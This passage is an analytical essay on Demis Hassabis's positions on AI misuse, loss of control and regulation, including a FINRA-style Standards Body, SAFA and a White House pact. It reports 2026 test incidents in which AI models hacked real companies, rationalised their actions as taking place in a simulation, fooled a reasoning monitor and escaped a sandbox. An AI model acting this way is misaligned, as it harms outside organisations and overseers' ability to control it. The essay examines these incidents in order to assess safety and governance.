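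On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who illicitly sell access to models that run on a company's servers. Open models are therefore part of the problem, as Hassabis feared, but attackers also gained access to closed models, even though their weights were private.

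The frameworks began as tools for authorised testing of an organisation's defences, so they closely fit Hassabis's dual-use dilemma, but the harm looks different from that in his toxin example. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and gaining no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. For this sort of misuse, patching systems may do more good than restricting models. No equivalent patch would protect people from a new toxin, so the NCSC's reassurance doesn't apply to biology.

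It may not last in computing either. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that point software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 1 December the agency described "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Criminals carried out the attacks of autumn 2026 with the tools they had by then, and those tools will improve.

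### Control and the argument from disagreement

Hassabis sets out four requirements for avoiding loss of control. People must be able to control AI systems, which means directing and stopping them. They must also be able to interpret what the systems are doing and understand them, ideally well enough to predict their behavior in untested situations. Finally, people must set guardrails that highly capable, self-improving systems can't move. This last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because a system that helps train its successor could weaken a guardrail, even by accident, unless the guardrail is somewhere the system can't reach.

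Perrigo asked whether AI would deceive people and escape human control by default, or whether this was a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. Hassabis replied that the risks were unknown. He said that very smart people, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, stood on both sides, and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". He took the disagreement as a sign that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk. He said control might turn out to be much easier than expected, but the risk was still significant, so researchers should measure it and deal with it in advance.

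Disagreement among experts suggests that the answer is unknown, but doesn't prove it. Experts with the same evidence can disagree because the evidence is thin, but also because they mean different things by "control", are thinking of different decades, or have careers that depend on the answer. One side may also have better arguments. An outsider who can't judge those arguments should be unsure, but Hassabis is an expert and could have said which ones he found convincing.

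The inference that the answer lies "somewhere in the middle" is much weaker. If two doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancerous, their disagreement doesn't make it likely that the lump is half cancerous. Controlling AGI may be easy or nearly impossible, and disagreement among experts doesn't especially support the view that it is moderately hard.

He may have meant a middling probability instead. Suppose half the experts put the chance of losing control at 90% and the other half put it at 1%. The ordinary average is 45.5%. Another standard method, the geometric mean of the odds (9 to 1 and 1 to 99), gives about 23%. The "middle" therefore depends on the method and on which experts are included. Either figure would be alarming for a disaster that might be permanent, although "somewhere in the middle" sounds soothing. Hassabis also said that the risk couldn't yet be quantified, which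 is hard to reconcile with placing it anywhere on a scale. On the most charitable reading, he was rejecting both certainty of disaster and certainty of safety, and the disagreement among experts does support that limited claim.

His call for research doesn't depend on the middle position. If a mistake could be irreversible and research could reveal it beforehand, research is worth doing even when the risk is fairly small. But he didn't say what should happen if AGI arrives before researchers have the answers. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis repeated that "even the experts disagree" and concluded that "cautious optimism" was the correct strategy. Uncertainty and high stakes justify the caution but not the optimism, for which he gave a separate reason. He was confident that people can solve the technical problems if they give themselves enough time, though he added that they currently weren't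 doing so.

Hassabis also said in the interview that there was "some evidence" that control might be easier than the most pessimistic people thought, but he didn't say what the evidence was. The break-ins of 2026 are a chance to check whether control is easier than those people thought.

### The break-ins during tests

Irregular's faulty tests affected models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July and that Google was the last to disclose. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. It said they had caused no damage and that it didn't consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what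 a system's developers intended. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said "the model acted appropriately", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own model, Claude. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it often described the real internet as a simulation.

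The models behaved quite differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Stopped in all three cases, after getting in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real and carried on, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Concluded that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Realised late in the run that its target was real, and stopped |

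In September Anthropic withdrew its first explanation. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and searched roughly 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which Claude read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It described both as forms of misalignment. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, had already argued that Claude had rationalised its behaviour and that Anthropic wasn't worried enough about it.

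Anthropic changed its mind largely because of experiments. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also reran the internal research model, which had originally stopped on its own. It continued the attack in most reruns, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck.

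That result is a reason for caution about Google's conclusion. If Gemini's three cases were independent, three stops out of three would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that stops only 37% of the time. Even a reliable stop would have come after Gemini had entered a stranger's system, so "appropriately" is a generous description of the whole episode, though a fair one of the stopping.

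Anthropic's findings also show how far developers are from meeting Hassabis's four demands:

- **Control.** The runs in the four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic discovered them weeks or months later.
- **Interpretation.** In July the company took the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.
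- **Understanding.** Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.
- **Guardrails.** One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Hassabis was worried about self-improving systems that can move their guardrails, but this model got past one simply by being wrong in writing.

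Other findings support his hope. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, which is far from the power-seeking Perrigo asked about. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Additional alignment training also reduced biased reasoning. These results suggest an engineering problem that further work can reduce, although 30% is still a high rate.

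The setting also exaggerates the danger to ordinary users. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

Not every incident was due to a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's models went further in July, when they broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

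On balance, the cases support half of Hassabis's hope. Anthropic's investigation found neither hidden goals nor concealment, both of which the most pessimistic people had expected. It did find that models can be dangerous without either, and that their makers can misread them for weeks. None of the cases involved a self-improving system more capable than its overseers, the kind pessimists expect to cause the serious trouble.

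### The end of the military pledge

Hassabis's account of misuse assumes that someone can tell good actors from bad ones. Perrigo tested this assumption by asking about military use. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis secured a contract clause forbidding military use of DeepMind's technology. Perrigo reports that the clause disappeared after several corporate restructurings, and that Google now sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

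Google had also publicly promised, in its 2018 AI principles, not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed those exclusions in February 2025, less than three months before TIME published the interview, and Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika announced the new principles in a blog post. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's flagship model, Gemini, the first on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to Pentagon staff.

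Perrigo asked whether Hassabis had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He added that open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's Llama had made capable AI a commodity that anyone could use for anything. Google's custom work would focus on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a "moral duty" to help. He insisted that the company's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

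That last claim is hard to accept. A ban exists so that nobody has to weigh the benefits case by case, possibly under pressure from a large customer. Replacing the ban with such a test changes the principle, even if the test is strict and, as Hassabis said, still consistent with international law and human rights.

His point about commodities has some force, since an army that can download a good model loses little if Google refuses to sell it one. But customers presumably pay Google for things a free download doesn't include, such as better models, computing power and support. The argument also weakens his case for keeping weights private, because if open models are good enough to make Google's refusal pointless, its secrecy is fairly pointless too. He can hold both views only if the gap between open and closed models matters for terrorists but hardly matters for armies.

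Hassabis's argument that the world is dangerous is stronger. A person can sincerely support a ban in 2014 and think it irresponsible in 2025, and work on cyber defence and biosecurity would directly reduce the misuse he fears. But he described those fields as the focus of Google's bespoke work, and that focus doesn't limit what a military does with the general models it buys. Every government can also call the world dangerous, and if they all act on that, they end up in the geopolitical race that Hassabis complained about in his July 2026 essay.

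In the profile, Perrigo asked what Hassabis might give up when AGI is within reach if he couldn't hold his red line while it was a distant promise. One abandoned pledge doesn't prove that the others will fail, and Hassabis may have changed his mind for the reasons he gave. But this pledge was in a contract, which made it firmer than most of the industry's safety promises, and it still didn't last. He also hasn't run the laboratory since August 2026, so his personal assurances bind Google even less than before. Promises to test models, release them gradually or withhold their weights will be more credible if someone outside the company can enforce them.

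## International standards, from a general call to a concrete proposal

In April 2025, Hassabis was already telling Perrigo that the world needed international standards on how developers build AI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He also wanted cooperation, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers". He reasoned that a system built in one country can spread worldwide. A country with strict rules for its own laboratories would therefore still be exposed to systems built in countries with laxer rules.

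In the companion profile, Perrigo writes that Hassabis had played a significant role in the three AI summits governments had held since 2023 and wanted more cooperation of that kind. US export controls on AI chips are meant to stop China's AI industry from overtaking Silicon Valley. Hassabis called them "fine", but he hoped to avoid choices that "end up in an antagonistic kind of situation". The Chinese government would probably see the controls as such a choice. Perrigo thought Hassabis might be disappointed, since both countries had recognized the power AGI could give them. Hassabis still expected rivals to cooperate on safety because it was "in everyone's self-interest".

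That may be true but not enough. If each country would prefer to be careful as long as its rival is too, the main problem is trust, and inspections could solve it. If each would prefer to race no matter what the other does, inspections won't help unless cheating is also punished. Hassabis didn't say which of these describes the US and China. Elsewhere in the interview he doubted that countries would act together quickly enough on climate change and was counting on technology instead. Coordinating on AI might be easier because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas billions of people burn fuel, but he didn't make that argument.

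He also didn't say who would write the standards, who would check that developers followed them, or what would happen to a company or country that refused.

### The framework of July 2026

Hassabis answered much of this in his essay on regulation, published on 14 July 2026. According to Axios, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. His case also gained support in June, when the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to go by. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

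He modelled his Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight", according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA can fine or expel firms, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to be members. Hassabis's organisation would start without a law requiring membership.

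The proposed body would first decide which models to test by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Hassabis would exempt models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities. Laboratories would voluntarily share each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around guardrails. They would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security.

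The laboratories would help design the first tests. Later the Standards Body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first. Once the process had proved reliable, passing the tests would become a condition of deployment in the US. If the danger became serious enough, the Standards Body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hoped that other countries would treat this as a starting point for shared standards.

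Suppose a French company plans to publish the weights of a new model on 1 June. The model scores above the thresholds, so the company gives the testers access on 2 May. They find that the model refuses to help anyone make a dangerous virus, but a little retraining removes the refusal. In the voluntary phase, the testers can only advise the company to hold the model back, and the company can still publish on schedule. In the compulsory phase, the model fails and the company can't deploy it in the US, but the company can still publish the weights in France, and an American can download them.

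A company that sells access through its own servers, however, loses its American customers if it fails. Hassabis's penalty therefore works better on companies that sell a service than on those that give their models away, which is an awkward weakness given his warning about open models.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model the day before release would comply. Even the full thirty days might be too short, since Anthropic took weeks or months to discover that Claude had broken into outside systems, even though it was examining its own model.

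The framework specifies who writes the standards and who checks them, and it partly addresses refusal, but it is narrower than the 2025 call. Hassabis had asked for standards on the goals developers give their systems and on how people use those systems. His tests mostly measure what a finished model can do and how it behaves, and they set no rules for how an army may use a model that has passed.

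Timing is a bigger gap, because review begins only when a company wants to release a model. One of the models that broke into real companies in 2026 was an internal research model. A laboratory could also use an unreleased system to help build its successor, and Hassabis expected the hardest problems of control to arise there. His framework is therefore better suited to addressing misuse than loss of control.

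### Five objections and a rival design

Nine days after the essay appeared, the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, in which Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five unresolved problems. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three think a body like FINRA could work, and they treat the problems as design requirements, not reasons for delay.

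They begin with independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the arrangement damaged public trust when the ratings proved wrong. To address this, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners. FINRA has a similar rule, but critics still worry that its public members can develop conflicts of interest. The three authors would go further and use only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment instead.

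I think the comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair. An issuer could switch to a more generous agency, which put pressure on all of them to rate generously. A single compulsory tester funded by a fixed levy would face much less of that pressure. But in Hassabis's voluntary phase a laboratory can withdraw, so the testers would depend most on the companies at the start, when the testers were still writing the rules.

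Companies currently decide for each release what evaluators may see, under non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis's plan guarantees access only once review is compulsory. Most of the people who can test frontier models well work in the private sector, and he wants substantial industry funding partly so that the Standards Body can hire them and pay for the computing power they need.

The Council on Foreign Relations piece points out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A test showing that a model can break into a power grid would be one. An organisation with early access to every leading model would also be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Hassabis would involve the National Laboratories, which are used to handling secrets, but he doesn't say in his essay how the Standards Body itself would be protected or who would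 decide which findings to classify.

Their point about measurement is the hardest to answer, because the science of testing frontier models isn't settled yet. Testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate issued in May may not describe a system that has changed by August. Quarterly updates keep the tests current but don't require earlier models to be retested. Hassabis does ask laboratories to deal with critical vulnerabilities after release, but that helps only if somebody finds them. If the tests are poor, making them compulsory gives users false confidence.

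The last objection is about legitimacy. The authors expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded organisation as the judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public would trust an organisation that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's essay leaves economic questions to society as a whole, which is sensible for a technical organisation but doesn't help with public trust.

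Amodei had proposed a different approach, an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. The FAA is a government agency that certifies new types of aircraft before airlines can fly them. A similar agency for AI would have authority from the start, and taxpayers could fund it, but it would still be short of experts. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and investigators criticised the arrangement after two crashes killed 346 people. Hassabis's body could pay better and change its tests faster, but Amodei's could block unsafe models sooner. The choice between them depends largely on how long the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal would last, and he gives no end date.

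### How an American body would become an international one

Hassabis hopes his US-led effort would "spur the international community to reach a consensus", but he doesn't explain how. The American market is probably the most promising route. A foreign developer that wants American customers would have to pass the tests, and would then have little reason to sell a different model elsewhere. The European Union has spread some of its product rules this way without a treaty. The method fails with a developer that can earn enough in its home market or that publishes its weights, and several leading Chinese laboratories could do either.

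Other governments could instead agree to recognise the Standards Body's results. Aviation shows that this can work, since regulators around the world long relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. But such trust is easily lost, as when China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did. An AI tester with no track record would have to earn this trust, and secrecy would make that harder. Allies would have to take its word for its most worrying results if it classified them, but sharing them might reveal how to carry out an attack.

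China is the most difficult case. A US-supervised organisation that could shut Chinese models out of the American market would look much like the chip controls. American motives in July were also mixed. Claims Journal, reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported that officials sped up their work on AI oversight after a new Chinese model set off a fall in AI-related shares. That week the Chinese startup Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems. China might accept common tests that its own experts help write and run, but then the US would no longer lead the body in the way Hassabis describes.

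### From a White House plan to a voluntary pact

At first the American half of the plan moved quickly. Within days of the essay, the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's version. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

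By August, officials had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

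The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had already been discussing a standards body. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work and traced the idea to Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to proceed without government oversight and to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

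SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. 李 writes that the organisers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, because a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work. They also did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. This is a serious omission from Hassabis's point of view, since he wanted the same tests for open and closed models and seats on the board for open-source representatives.

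It also strengthens the complaint of Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who gets to write them. His complaint also has legal force without government supervision, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking American antitrust law. Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Under the July framework, a federally supervised body could have coordinated such a slowdown with a stronger legal basis than SAFA would have.

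On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House pact, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls, outside evaluations and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the pact "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports that the companies don't have to publish their audit results.

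The designs differ most in what happens to a company that says no.

| Design | Who sets the standards | Who checks | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | A mostly independent board under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies | Nothing at first, later the US market |
| Amodei's agency | The government | The agency | It can block the model |
| SAFA, as planned | An industry organisation | Outside auditors, perhaps SAFA too | Not yet decided |
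| White House pact | Each company, within broad terms | Outside evaluators and a board committee | No penalty |

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the pact as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) had earlier argued for independent standards and audits, and against a regulator under White House control. The freezing of Anthropic's models gives that argument some support, because a government that can halt a product overnight without settled rules could also use a regulator against companies it dislikes. But standards independent of the White House could still carry penalties. The pact's text mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called the pact "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*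 (Basu, 2026).

Hassabis wanted his organisation working "before year-end". SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December 2026. Even if it opens on time, it will lack the federal supervision and eventual legal force he proposed.

Outside the US, governments mostly issued appeals. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the next day Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, Stan reports. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines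 or common limits on risk.

Google, the US and China didn't sign. Google's absence is awkward for Hassabis, who was by then its parent company's chief scientist, although the text was so weak that signing would have committed the company to very little. The two governments' absence matters more. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Even if countries meet that deadline, they will have only about eleven months before the earliest date in Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI.

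Hassabis had sounded more cautious about legislation in October. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that hurried laws on a poorly understood technology would almost inevitably be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. This caution fits his framework, in which testers learn from a voluntary phase before anything becomes compulsory. It is harder to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that compulsory rules "could quickly follow", or with his belief that AGI is two to three years away, which leaves little time for learning.

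The remark is too strong as a general rule. A clumsy 30-day review might delay a useful medical tool, and a bad test might reassure people wrongly, but officials can correct a test at the next quarterly update, while nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model. Some regulation would be worse than none, such as a licence so expensive that only three companies could afford it. The remark is a good reason to make early rules narrow and easy to revise, as Hassabis had already done in his framework, but a poor reason to leave the voluntary phase without an end date, especially now that no government has agreed to carry out the compulsory phase.
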